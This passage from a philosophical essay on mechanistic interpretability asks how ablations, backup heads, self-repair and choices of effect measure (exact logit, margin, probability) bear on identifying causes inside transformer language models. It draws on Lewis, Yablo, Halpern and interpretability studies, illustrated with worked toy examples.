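Jovanović, in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, agrees with Paul Noordhof that Lewis can answer Schaffer. Pam is in the same position as Jones, because Bob has to watch for her signal before he decides what to do. Her pressing the button influences the signal in the part of the wire that Bob watches. By the time the signal has passed that part, Bob has decided not to act, so from then on changing the signal would change what happens to Vic. The first step involves little influence, since the signal is either there or not, whatever Pam does. Jovanović thinks it is enough, because the definition requires only that some of the resulting alterations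 differ. This reply shows that Pam's action is a cause, but it doesn't explain why Bob's watching is not. To explain that, Lewis would have to say that using a switchboard is too distant an alteration of watching.

Jovanović finds a similar case from Hall, who credits it to Yablo, much harder to answer. Billy throws a Smart Rock, which has sensors, a computer and its own engine. It tracks Suzy's rock all the way to the bottle. If her rock had strayed even slightly at any point, the Smart Rock would have broken the bottle at exactly the same time and in exactly the same way. Because the tracking never stops, no later change to Suzy's rock would have changed the shattering, so Lewis can't find a middle step. One could object that even a Smart Rock needs some time to react. Jovanović replies that this is only a fact about physics, and that an analysis of the concept of causation should also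 work under other laws.

That objection is a good one for a transformer. The layers run in a fixed order, and later heads can compensate for a change in an earlier head only when their own layers run. After the last of these heads has run, changing the earlier head's vector in the sum would change the logit, even if the later heads would have cancelled the same change made earlier. The middle step that Lewis needs therefore always exists, and researchers already test it when they measure a head's direct effect. The total effect could still be zero if the later heads compensated exactly for the change.

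## Redundancy that remains when the effect is the exact logit

In the example so far, every head affects the logit for "Paris". Removing H1 lowered the logit by exactly 2 because the other heads kept adding the same amounts. In a real transformer, removing one head can also change what later heads add. If a later head fully compensates for the removal, even the exact logit stays the same.

Suppose the model has a seventh head, H7, in a later layer than H1. H7 adds nothing to the "Paris" logit in the actual run but adds 2 when H1's output is missing.

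| What the researcher does | H1 adds | H7 adds | Paris logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Removes H1 and lets H7 recompute | 0 | 2 | 13.3 |
| Removes H1 but holds H7 at its recorded output | 0 | 0 | 11.3 |
| Removes H7 | 2 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Removes both | 0 | 0 | 11.3 |

H1 has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of zero. So the claim that every contributing head makes a difference to the exact logit is true of direct effects but not always of total effects.

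We could try to restore the dependence by including the logits of all other tokens in the effect. This works if H7's output differs from H1's in some way. But if H7 writes the same vector that H1 did, every logit stays the same, so the dependence is still missing.

A perfect backup is unlikely, so suppose that H7 adds only 1.9 when H1 is missing. Removing H1 then lowers the logit from 13.3 to 13.2, so the exact logit depends on H1 again, but the fall of 0.1 is only a twentieth of what H1 contributed. Removing H5 also lowers the logit by 0.1, so a researcher who ranked the heads by the effect of removing them would rank H1 and H5 equally.

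This is a case of preemption, like the two assassins. H1 supplied the 2 and H7 supplied nothing, so H1 should count as a cause of the logit and H7 should not. Halpern's revised definition gives this answer. Removing H1 lowers the logit if we hold H7 at its actual output of zero, while removing H7 doesn't change the logit whatever we hold fixed. Simply ablating H1 misses this because H7 recomputes its output.

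### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

An early example comes from a 2022 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Attention heads called name movers raise the logit of the right name, and others, called negative name movers, lower it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that when the name movers were removed, backup name movers began to do the same job and the negative name movers had less effect.

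Mueller classifies backup heads as cases of preemption. He points out that researchers can find them by removing the known heads and checking which other components then start to matter.

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B, using 1,209 factual prompts. For each prompt, they recorded every layer's direct effect on the logit of the top token, measured relative to the average logit. They then replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, ran the model again, and recalculated the direct effects of the later layers. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they averaged the results of 15 replacements.

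In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The late MLPs, which often lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, also responded by lowering it less once an attention layer that had been raising it was removed.

In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. If later components did the same for H1, removing it would lower the logit for "Paris" by 0.6 instead of 2. On average, the responses didn't fully make up for the removal of any attention layer after the thirteenth. A perfect backup could still occur on some individual prompt, but this suggests that the exact logit usually still depends on the removed layer, though by much less than the layer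 contributed.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model was trained without dropout. They speculate that training itself sometimes damages parts of a network, which would reward models that can work without them.

### Repair without a backup

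Some of the apparent repair comes from normalisation rather than from other components. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that self-repair was imperfect and noisy, and they doubted that it had a single mechanism. They traced some of it to late neurons that oppose a head's effect and do so less when the head is removed. They traced some to normalisation, since removing a head tends to shrink σ, which amplifies everything that is left.

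Suppose that no other head responds when H1 is removed, but that σ falls by 15 percent, a deliberately large figure. The logit for "Paris" is then 11.3 / 0.85, or 13.3, the same as before. Nothing has replaced H1's contribution, though, and the logit for "Rome" has risen from 10 to 11.8. The exact logit of "Paris" doesn't depend on H1 here, but only because the scale changed.

Removing the top 4 components from Oskin's baseline model lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42 percent of their summed contributions. The figure was 50 percent for the top 16 and 47 percent for the top 64. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair.

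The change in σ may also explain some of the shortfall, because these figures are for a single token's logit. In OpenAI's released GPT-2, the corresponding ratio was negative, which would mean that removing a token's main supporters raised its logit. Oskin calls this an impossible value for a measure of damage and attributes it to the general rise in all the logits.

In the baseline, about half of the predicted loss still occurred, so the exact logit did depend on the removed components. But inferring the components' contributions from that loss would underestimate them by about half.

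### Changing a signal by degrees

An ordinary ablation compares a component's actual output with one replacement, so it can't show whether a later head switches on when an earlier one fails or changes in proportion to the earlier head's output. Ahmad and colleagues tested this by changing a component's signal in steps.

Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were asked whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in what it said about the subject. The effect was a margin between logits, the average for tokens such as "True" minus the average for tokens such as "False", with the sign reversed for false statements.

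In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the whole effect on the answer. These neurons are the core. To change a core neuron's signal, the researchers took its activation on the statement, a, and the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner statement, m. They then set the neuron to

activation at dose λ = m + λ(a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was. A dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint, where it no longer favours either answer, and a dose of −1 gives it the activation it has on the partner statement. For example, if a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 3. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement, as many ablations do, is a dose of −1.5. This more than reverses the signal, though the researcher probably meant to remove it.

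Replacing an activation with its average comes closer to a dose of 0, but not on every prompt. In GPT-2 small, replacing one name mover's output with its average gave a dose above 1 or below −1 for 40 percent of the prompt pairs. Studies that remove the same component can therefore change it in quite different ways.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much certain later components contributed to the margin. They replaced a component's activation with the one it had on the partner statement, under the same intervention on the core, and recorded how far the margin fell. They then fitted a straight line:

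contribution = own + γλ

The slope is γ, and "own" is the component's contribution at a dose of 0. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, it contributes less as the signal weakens, and they call it a relay.

Of the 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance in contributions at doses of ½ and −½, depending on the model. This counts against a switch, since the contribution of a component that switched on at some point would have stayed level until then.

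A slight curve predicted the responses at intermediate doses better than a straight line did, and most responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The figure of 68 counts components whose responses had a clear slope, which a curved response can also have. "Nearly linear within the normal range" is a fair description, and the paper's appendix claims no more than this, although the main text calls the relationship a law.

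The researchers repeated the experiment on the name movers in GPT-2 small, using a task and heads that other people had already chosen. Seven of the ten later heads followed the pattern, and all seven were counterweights. A negative name mover had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. Callum McDougall and colleagues had found that this head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. The slopes of the five backup name movers among the seven add up to only about −0.31. On this measure, most of the repair comes from a head that stops suppressing the answer, and less comes from heads that add support for it.

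These results cover only two tasks, each with a single answer position. In the larger models, the researchers also considered only components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The split between counterweights and relays may therefore be weak evidence about a model's components in general.

### Is "backup" the wrong word?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair happens because later components already oppose the core in the intact model, and removing the core releases that opposition rather than triggering a reaction to damage. As evidence, they show that the weights alone partly predict how steep each slope will be. The more closely a core neuron's output vector matched what a later component reads, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82.

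One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma fits their description well. In the intact model, it lowered the margin for true statements by 1.42. According to the fitted line, it still lowered the margin by about 0.33 when the core's signal was gone. It raised the margin, by 0.47, only when the signal was reversed. Calling this neuron a backup would be misleading, because removing the signal only made it lower the margin by less.

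But a negative slope doesn't always mean this. McGrath and colleagues use two toy models to show that a component can have no total effect for different reasons. In one, a later component supplies whatever is missing, and in the other, the later component erases whatever the earlier one wrote. We can build versions of both from H1 and H7, with H7 responding in proportion to H1's output.

| H1 adds | A backup H7 adds | Total | An opposing H7 adds | Total |
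|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, H7's contribution rises by 1 whenever H1's falls by 1, so the slopes are identical and the total never changes. To tell the cases apart, we have to look at what H7 contributes in the intact model. In the backup case it contributes nothing, so the 2 that H1 supplies reaches the logit, while in the opposing case H7's contribution is negative and cancels everything H1 supplies.

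Some of the components that Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights look more like backup. One neuron in layer 24 of Mistral contributes about 0.002 to the margin in the intact model and 0.095 at a dose of 0, according to the line they fitted. On average over true and false statements, it does almost nothing in the intact model and gradually supports the answer more as the core's signal weakens.

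A component can still be a backup if its response existed before the ablation. A network's weights stay the same during an ablation, so every response to it was already there in some sense. Ordinary backups also exist before they are needed, as the second assassin was ready to shoot before anyone knew whether the first would. The experiments give good evidence against a sudden switch and show that some components are better described as opponents, but they don't show that there are no backups.

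The difference affects how much credit H1 deserves. In the backup case, its direct effect of 2 is a good measure of what it supplied, and its total effect of zero hides this. In the opposing case, the total effect is more informative, because adding H1 to the network did not change the logit. Mueller gives a similar example, which he credits to Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved his life, but he would also have lived if the boulder had never moved.

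Halpern's definition counts H1 as a cause in both cases, though we might want it to separate them. If we hold H7 at its actual output, whether 0 or −2, removing H1 lowers the logit by 2. That is correct for the sum as it was computed, but when H7's output is −2, it leaves out that H7 was subtracting 2 only because H1 was adding it.

### Two causes that saturate a third

Redundancy can also survive in a graded effect without backups. Mueller considers the objection that overdetermination is a problem only for all-or-nothing effects, while the quantities in a neural network are continuous. He accepts that continuous effects make partial causes easier to handle, but argues that the problem remains.

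His example has two neurons, A1 and A2, that both activate a third, B. Either of them is enough to bring B close to its maximum, so having both adds little. To put numbers on this, suppose that B's contribution to the logit for "Paris" follows an S-shaped curve:

B's contribution = 2 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is B's total input. It is −4 without A1 and A2, and each of them adds 8. With both active, x is 12 and B contributes almost exactly 2. If we remove one of them, x falls to 4 and B still contributes 1.96. If we remove both, x is −4 and B contributes 0.04.

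The exact logit does depend on both A1 and A2, but removing either one alone changes it by only 0.04, less than half the effect of removing H5. Removing both changes it by 1.96. Measuring direct effects, which helped with the backup head, doesn't help here because A1 and A2 affect the logit only through B. A researcher who looks at direct effects will find B but not the neurons that activated it.

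In this example, each neuron still makes some difference, so the logit is not strictly overdetermined. But the difference can also be zero. Suppose a ReLU neuron, which outputs zero for any negative input, would have an input of 1 without two heads that each subtract 3. Its input is −5 with both heads and −2 with either one alone, so it outputs zero in both cases. Unless the heads also affect the logit in some other way, removing either one alone leaves the logit unchanged, so its exact value is overdetermined.

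Mueller also points out that researchers usually choose a minimum effect size and keep only the components above it. This turns a graded result into a list of causes and non-causes, which can again leave out redundant causes. A minimum of 0.05 would exclude both A1 and A2, although together they are responsible for an effect of nearly 2. A minimum of 0.2 would also exclude H1 in the version where H7 adds 1.9.

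Mueller argues that missing even a few components can be a problem, because the misses may not be random. If a network encodes some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers will keep missing the same kinds. He recommends activating components where they are normally inactive, as well as removing them where they are active. In our example, when A1 and A2 are both off, switching on either one raises the logit by 1.93.

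### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea systematic for circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for its behaviour on a task. It sorts the connections in a circuit into three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, the receiving component works only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately.

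Researchers can test a connection by removal or by restoration. In removal, they run the normal prompt and replace one signal with its value from an altered prompt, such as one with a different name. In restoration, they run the altered prompt and put back one signal from the normal run. Chen and colleagues show that removal finds every input to an AND gate but can miss inputs to an OR gate, while the reverse is true of restoration. Both tests find the inputs to an ADDER gate.

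We can see why from the neurons A1, A2 and B. With B's other input at −4, they behave like an OR gate. If we lower that input to −12, B needs both neurons, and the same curve behaves like an AND gate. For the ADDER gate, suppose A1 and A2 each add 1 directly to the logit.

| Gate | Added to Paris with neither input | With one | With both | Change when one is removed | Change when one is restored |
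|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.04 | 1.96 | 2.00 | −0.04 | +1.93 |
| AND | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.96 | −1.93 | +0.04 |
| ADDER | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 |

Some search methods that work by removal find only part of an OR gate. A search that tests one connection at a time, starting with A1, will discard A1 because removing it hardly matters, and then keep A2 because the gate's output now depends on it. If the search starts with A2, it keeps A1 instead. Chen and colleagues found that circuits did vary more from run to run when they relied on removal alone than when they combined both tests.

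They classify a connection as AND if only removal finds it, OR if only restoration finds it, and ADDER if both do. To check this, they removed one or two connections into the same component in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. They measured the change in the model's output probabilities, a graded effect that doesn't depend on the top token alone. Removing one input to an OR gate made little difference. Removing a second input added little damage for AND gates but much more for ADDER gates.

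The result for OR gates partly follows from how they were identified, since a connection counts as OR only if the removal test missed it. The comparison of one removal with two is stronger evidence because the classification doesn't guarantee its result. The inputs to OR gates also tended to come from heads with the same function in the circuit, as we would expect if they were backups, whereas AND gates combined heads with different functions.

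The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER gates depend heavily on the search method. A greedy search, which tests connections one by one, found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. A method that learns which connections to keep found far more ADDER connections than AND or OR connections. Chen and colleagues explain that this method evaluates each connection by its own effect, which disadvantages gates that share one effect among several inputs. The counts also depend on searching for equally many connections by removal and by restoration. If one search finds more connections than the other, some ADDER connections will look like AND or OR. We therefore can't use these proportions to measure how much of a model's computation is redundant, although ADDER gates contributed more to the output than the other two kinds.

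### Redundancy in the network and in the description

H1 and H2 in the original example are inputs to an ADDER gate, so they look redundant only when the effect is the top token. The redundancy of H1 and H7, or of A1 and A2, comes from how the network computes the logit, so it remains even when the effect is the exact logit.

We can tell these apart by comparing the effect of removing two components together with the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

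| Pair | Fall in the Paris logit without the first | Without the second | Without both | Joint fall minus the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| H1 and H7, as a perfect backup | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A1 and A2, as an OR gate | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 1.9 |

If the last number is zero, the exact logit shows each component's full effect, and any redundancy comes from looking only at the top token. If it is positive, each component partly hides the effect of removing the other. Ahmad and colleagues found something like this in models with two core neurons. At low doses, weakening both neurons changed the later components by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each one alone, because when they weakened only one, the other still carried part of the signal.

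If H7 opposes H1, the comparison also gives 2, so a researcher still has to check what H7 contributes in the intact model. The comparison works only for pairs that someone has thought to test. Mueller notes that a backup is easier to find because removing a known cause exposes it, whereas with two equal causes there may be no known cause to start from.

Both sources of redundancy can help keep the same token on top. Removing H1 and H2 from the original six heads makes "Rome" the top token. If H7 is a perfect backup for H1, removing the same two heads leaves "Paris" on top at 11.3. {H1, H2} is then no longer a flipping set, but {H1, H2, H7} is. To measure how much of a token's resilience comes from surplus support alone, a researcher can repeat the removals while holding all later components at their recorded outputs. H7 then stays at zero, and removing H1 and H2 again makes "Rome" the top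 token.

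## The margin between two tokens as the effect

In the earlier case where removing H1 also shrank σ, the exact logit for "Paris" and the top token both stayed the same. But the logit for "Rome" rose to 11.8, so the margin between "Paris" and "Rome" fell from 3.3 to 1.5. A researcher who treats this margin as the effect can see that H1 mattered.

The margin between two tokens is a less fragile effect than their exact logits, because many pairs of logits have the same gap between them. It is more fragile than the top token, because "Paris" can be the top token by any margin.

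### What all the logits share

The softmax formula shows why adding the same number k to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

exp(logit(t) + k) / Σₛ exp(logit(s) + k) = eᵏ exp(logit(t)) / (eᵏ Σₛ exp(logit(s))) = p(t)

The factor eᵏ cancels, and the ranking stays the same. Logits of 113.3 and 110 would make the model behave exactly as it does with 13.3 and 10, whether it decodes greedily or samples. An explanation of why the "Paris" logit was exactly 13.3 therefore partly explains something that has no effect on what the model writes.

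This shared part can be large. Oskin gives a typical logit for the predicted token of 12.3 in his baseline, 23.6 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and −77.8 in OpenAI's GPT-2. GPT-2's other tokens have even lower logits, and the value −77.8 does not measure the model's confidence.

Ratios of logits have the same problem. With H1 and H3 removed, the logit for "Paris" is 98 percent of the highest logit. Adding 100 to every logit would raise this to 99.8 percent without changing the model's behavior.

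### Contributions to a margin

Logits are sums of contributions, so the difference between two logits is too. With σ fixed, the margin of token a over token b is

margin(a, b) = Σ [κ(c, a) − κ(c, b)], summed over all components c

Anything that a component adds equally to both tokens drops out, so H6 contributes 3 to the exact logit and nothing to the margin.

The margin is also the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. A margin of 3.3 means that "Paris" is about 27 times as probable as "Rome". Removing H1 lowers the margin to 1.3 and the odds to about 3.7 to 1. A fall of 2 divides the odds by about 7.4 wherever the margin starts. The top token changes when its margin over the strongest rival crosses zero, whereas a single logit has no such threshold.

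H6 can still affect the model's behaviour, because it adds to the logits of only two tokens. Suppose a third token, "France", had a logit of 9 and none of the six heads affected it.

| Component | Adds to the Paris logit | Adds to the margin over Rome | Adds to the margin over France |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| H2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| H3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| H4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| H5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
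| H6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Rest of the network | 5.2 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
| Total | 13.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

H6 contributes more than any other head to the margin of "Paris" over "France", but nothing to the margin of "Paris" over "Rome". It raises the logits of city names, so it helps explain why the model output a city at all.

### "Paris" rather than "Rome"

Philosophers have proposed similar contrasts for causation in general. Most assume that causation relates two things, a cause and an effect, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes three alternatives that add a contrast. One, inspired by Bas van Fraassen's work on explanation, adds it to the effect, as in "c causes e rather than e*". Another, based on Christopher Hitchcock's work, adds it to the cause, as in "c rather than c* causes e". Schaffer defended a version with both contrasts in his 2005 paper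 *Contrastive Causation*.

People often mark a contrast by emphasis. Someone who asks why *Suzy* threw the rock wants to know why she did it rather than someone else, while someone who asks why Suzy threw the *rock* wants to know why she didn't pick something softer. Hitchcock, in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* (1996), notes that philosophers had studied such emphasis in causal claims and in why-questions almost entirely separately, and offers one account of both.

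The question "Why did the model output 'Paris'?" is incomplete in the same way. It could mean why "Paris" rather than "Rome", or why "Paris" rather than "France", and H6 is relevant to only one of these.

Naming a rival token does not remove the redundancy, though. If H1 had added nothing, the model would still have output "Paris" rather than "Rome", so it is false that H1's actual output, rather than zero, caused that choice. The alternative to which we compare H1's output matters more here. If H1 had produced its output from the Colosseum prompt instead, the model would have output "Rome". So H1's actual output, rather than its Colosseum output, caused the model to choose "Paris" rather than "Rome".

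A researcher might allow both alternatives at once. *Causation and contrast classes*, an article in *Philosophical Studies*, defends a view like Schaffer's and concludes that causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where all or none of the alternatives to the cause are related in the right way to the alternatives to the effect. Here one alternative leads to "Rome" and the other doesn't, so on this view, whether H1 was a cause has no definite answer until she chooses one of them.

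The margin measures how far apart the scores of the two tokens in the contrastive question are. H1's output, rather than an output of zero, caused the margin to be 3.3 rather than 1.3. This is true even though "Paris" scores higher in both cases.

In at least 95 percent of Oskin's pairs of passages with different predictions, the losing token's net contribution was still positive. It lost because the winning token got more support, by a median of three to five logits depending on the model.

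Oskin then tried to reverse the outcomes. Removing eight of the main components supporting the winning token changed the prediction in 30 to 72 percent of the pairs. Removing eight of the components that lowered the losing token made that token win in only 8 to 26 percent, and he says that the same would have happened with any other token. The two tokens also shared some of their main supporting components, with a Jaccard index of 0.14 to 0.33. A shared component explains "Paris" rather than "Rome" only to the extent that it supports one token more than the other.

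### When the logit and the margin disagree

A component that raises a token's logit usually also raises its margin over the strongest rival, so researchers will usually find the same direction of effect whichever they report. The directions differ if the logit rises while the margin falls, or the reverse. Oskin checked whether the two move together by removing growing numbers of components and recording the fall in both the predicted token's logit and its margin.

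| Model | Disagreement at the median removal size | At the worst size | Steps where removing more did less damage, by logit | By margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's baseline | 3% | 17% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5% | 17% | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 30% | 40% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 39% | 45% | 4 | 0 |

In the first two models, the choice between the logit and the margin rarely matters. In GPT-2, the two change in the same direction only slightly more than half the time. A researcher who had tested only the baseline would have had no reason to suspect the disagreement.

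Oskin attributes the disagreement to the rise in all the logits when removals shrink σ. He treats this rise as a shift common to every logit, which cancels from the margin. Strictly, dividing by a smaller σ multiplies the logits instead of adding to them, so it increases a positive margin too, but can't make it negative. This increase is why the margin in the opening example was 1.5 and not 1.3.

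Normalisation may not fully explain what happens in GPT-2, where the predicted token's logit is typically far below zero. Dividing a negative logit by a smaller number would lower it further. Another possibility is that the removed components had been lowering every logit. Oskin's contributions leave out whatever a component adds equally to all tokens, but the measured logit includes it. With logits near −78, a small proportional change in this shared part could easily exceed a margin of a few logits.

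The median damage never fell as he removed more components, which he also counts in the margin's favour. This is good evidence, but the pattern isn't guaranteed, because a component that adds 1 to "Paris" and 1.5 to "Rome" counts as a supporter of "Paris", yet removing it would increase the margin.

The logit for GPT-2's predicted token really did rise in many of these runs, and anyone explaining its exact value has to account for that. But the rise alone doesn't show that the model had become more likely to output the token.

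### Half a margin and no changed prediction

The margin can change even when the top token stays the same. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, scored the same interventions by both measures. They used GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John, where the model normally prefers the right name by an average margin of 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1. They tried to make the model output the wrong name by copying activations from a prompt with the two names in the opposite order.

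Their main score is the fraction of the margin that the intervention removes:

fractional loss = 1 − (margin after / margin before)

A score of 0 percent means no change, and 100 percent means the two names are tied. A second measure was how often the model output the wrong name. Some interventions replaced all of a component's activations, while others changed them along only one direction, which amounts to replacing a single weighted sum of them.

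| What they replaced | Average loss of margin | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the layer 8 MLP's activations | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found by optimisation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream, computed from the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

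The direction in the MLP removed almost half of the margin but changed only about one prediction in 24. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in margin because several components often contribute to the same signal. They argue that a component that consistently removes half of the margin is important even if it never changes the answer alone, since three such components together would. If the effects add up, one such intervention lowers the margin from 3.5 to about 1.9, two lower it to about 0.2 and three to about −1.4. Self-repair could make the real total effect smaller.

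The average score can also misrepresent how often the prediction changes. According to Makelov and colleagues, a score above 100 percent means the intervention makes the model prefer the wrong name more often than not. But the last direction scored 111.5 percent and changed fewer than half of the predictions. A few prompts that started with small margins may have raised the average, because the same change is a larger fraction of a small margin. The model may also sometimes have output a token other than the two names.

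A large loss of margin also doesn't show that the model normally uses what the researchers changed. Replacing the whole MLP's activations had no such effect, and Makelov and colleagues call the result an illusion because, they argue, changing the one direction activated a normally dormant pathway. The margin correctly measured what the intervention did, but the intervention put the model in a state that these prompts don't normally produce.

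### Margins and probabilities

Probability is also a graded measure, and like the margin, it doesn't change when all logits shift by the same amount. But Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the two measures can rank parts of a model differently. They ran a model on an altered prompt, restored some of its activations from the normal run, and measured how far the output moved back toward the right answer.

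One test on GPT-2 XL used facts about named subjects. When the altered prompt named a different subject, restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token had 4.33 times as much effect as restoring them at its middle tokens, measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much measured by the margin. With random noise added to the subject instead, the ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by the margin, so the middle tokens had the larger effect on the margin.

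Probability can also miss components that oppose the right answer. On the task with Mary and John, Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. An opposing head therefore had to lower the right name's probability by at least 0.027. But the altered prompt had already reduced that probability to 0.03 on average, so it had almost no room to fall. One of the two known negative name movers lowered it by only 0.022, so probability missed it, while the margin detected both. With a stronger alteration, the probability started at 0.0005 and detected neither head.

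Zhang and Nanda conclude that researchers should generally avoid probability as a measure. Because probability cannot fall below zero, it can hide the effect of a head that lowers an already improbable token. This matters even if lowering a probability of 0.03 changes little in what the model writes, because the same head may have a large effect on the normal prompt, where the right name is probable.

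Their results also show that the contrast matters for the cause. When they altered only the second mention of the repeated name, both measures missed two of the three name movers. Almost all of their methods found all three when they instead altered the names in the first part of the sentence. The choice of prompt determined which alternative outputs they compared the heads with.

More recent work connects the two measures. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, compares how far a change moves the logits with how much it changes the probabilities. Both can be written in terms of margins. If Δ(s, t) is the change in the margin between tokens s and t, and V is the size of the vocabulary, then

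logit distance = (1/V) Σ Δ(s, t)²

change in probabilities ≈ ½ Σ p(s) p(t) Δ(s, t)²

Both sums run over every pair of tokens, and the second is accurate for small changes. The logit distance counts all pairs equally, although almost all of the roughly 1.25 billion pairs in a 50,000-token vocabulary are between tokens that the model would never output. The second sum gives weight only to pairs in which both tokens are plausible. If "Paris" and "Rome" were tied, a small change in their margin would count about seven times as much as it does with their probabilities at 96 and 4 percent.

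Xu tested whether this matters in ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters, by changing the final sum along the 5 percent of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average changed the probabilities several times as much. Between 85 and 99 percent of the extra change involved the two leading tokens, either shifting probability between them or changing their joint share. The effect varied a lot across texts, and the total change in probabilities exceeded that from random changes in only 47 to 68 percent of them.

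Xu studied directions in the final sum, not heads or neurons, and did not test whether rankings of components go wrong in the same way. Still, the result is a reason to prefer margins between plausible tokens over a measure that treats every token in the vocabulary equally.

### Choosing the rival

The researcher has to choose which token's logit to subtract. In the task with Mary and John, the other name in the prompt is the obvious choice. For the Eiffel Tower, it could be "Rome", "France" or something else, and H6's contribution in the table above is 0 or 3 depending on the choice.

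The strongest rival seems a neutral choice, and it is the only one for which a margin of zero always marks a change of top token, but which token is the strongest rival can change during the experiment. With "France" at 9, removing H6 lowers "Paris" to 10.3 and "Rome" to 7, so "France" becomes the strongest rival. The margin over the strongest rival falls from 3.3 to 1.3. This fall of 2 matches neither of H6's contributions in the table, because contributions add up only when the rival stays the same, and here the researcher subtracts a different token after the removal than before it.

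Another option is the average of all tokens, which Oskin's contributions already use. This removes the part that all logits share without having to pick a token. However, H6 keeps almost all of its credit, because raising two tokens out of 50,000 barely changes the average. A researcher can also average over a chosen group, as Ahmad and colleagues did with words for "true" and "false".

Zhang and Nanda think the margin should leave out some components. In the task with Mary and John, a head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't help choose between the two, and subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels its effect. But the subtraction also hides why the model produced a name instead of some other word. Chughtai and colleagues found heads that respond to "country of" by raising the logits of many countries. These heads would largely disappear from a margin between two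 countries, although the model depends on them to answer with a country.

The margin doesn't shorten the list of causes much, either. A component can be left out only if it adds exactly the same amount to both tokens, and even H5 contributes 0.1. But the margin does provide a meaningful scale. H5 contributes 3 percent of the lead over "Rome" and H1 contributes 61 percent, and these shares, unlike shares of the 13.3 logit, don't depend on where the logits are centred. The researcher still has to choose how small a share she can ignore.

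## Which effect a mechanistic claim should name

Whether a researcher can ignore a small contribution depends on what she wants to explain. She can ignore H5 if she wants to know why the model output "Paris", but not if she wants to know why the margin was exactly 3.3. So she has to choose the effect before deciding what to ignore, and there are good reasons for each option.

### The case for the top token

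In *Mental Causation* (1992), Yablo imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. She would have pecked at any other shade of red, so Yablo thinks we should name the triangle's redness as the cause, not its being scarlet. Under this requirement, which he calls proportionality, a cause should include everything the effect needed and no further detail.

If the effect is that "Paris" came top, the exact contributions of the six heads are like the exact shade of the triangle. The proportional cause is that H1, H2 and H3 together added more than 2.2 to the margin over "Rome". In the philosopher James Woodward's 2010 version of the idea, a good description of a cause shows which changes to the cause would have changed the effect, and doesn't distinguish between alternatives that lead to the same result. "More than 2.2" does both, because with everything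 else unchanged, "Paris" wins when the total is above 2.2 and "Rome" wins when it is below.

This is a good reason not to give a list of exact contributions as the cause of a token. But it doesn't show that the token is the right effect. Proportionality only matches a cause to an effect that someone has already chosen, and if that effect is a logit of 13.3, the exact contributions are proportional to it.

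Under greedy decoding, the model adds the top token to the text and discards the logits, so the logits affect the rest of the text only through that token. If the token's logit had been 11.3 instead of 13.3, the model would have written the same text, as long as the token still ranked first. An explanation of what the model wrote therefore doesn't need the exact logit.

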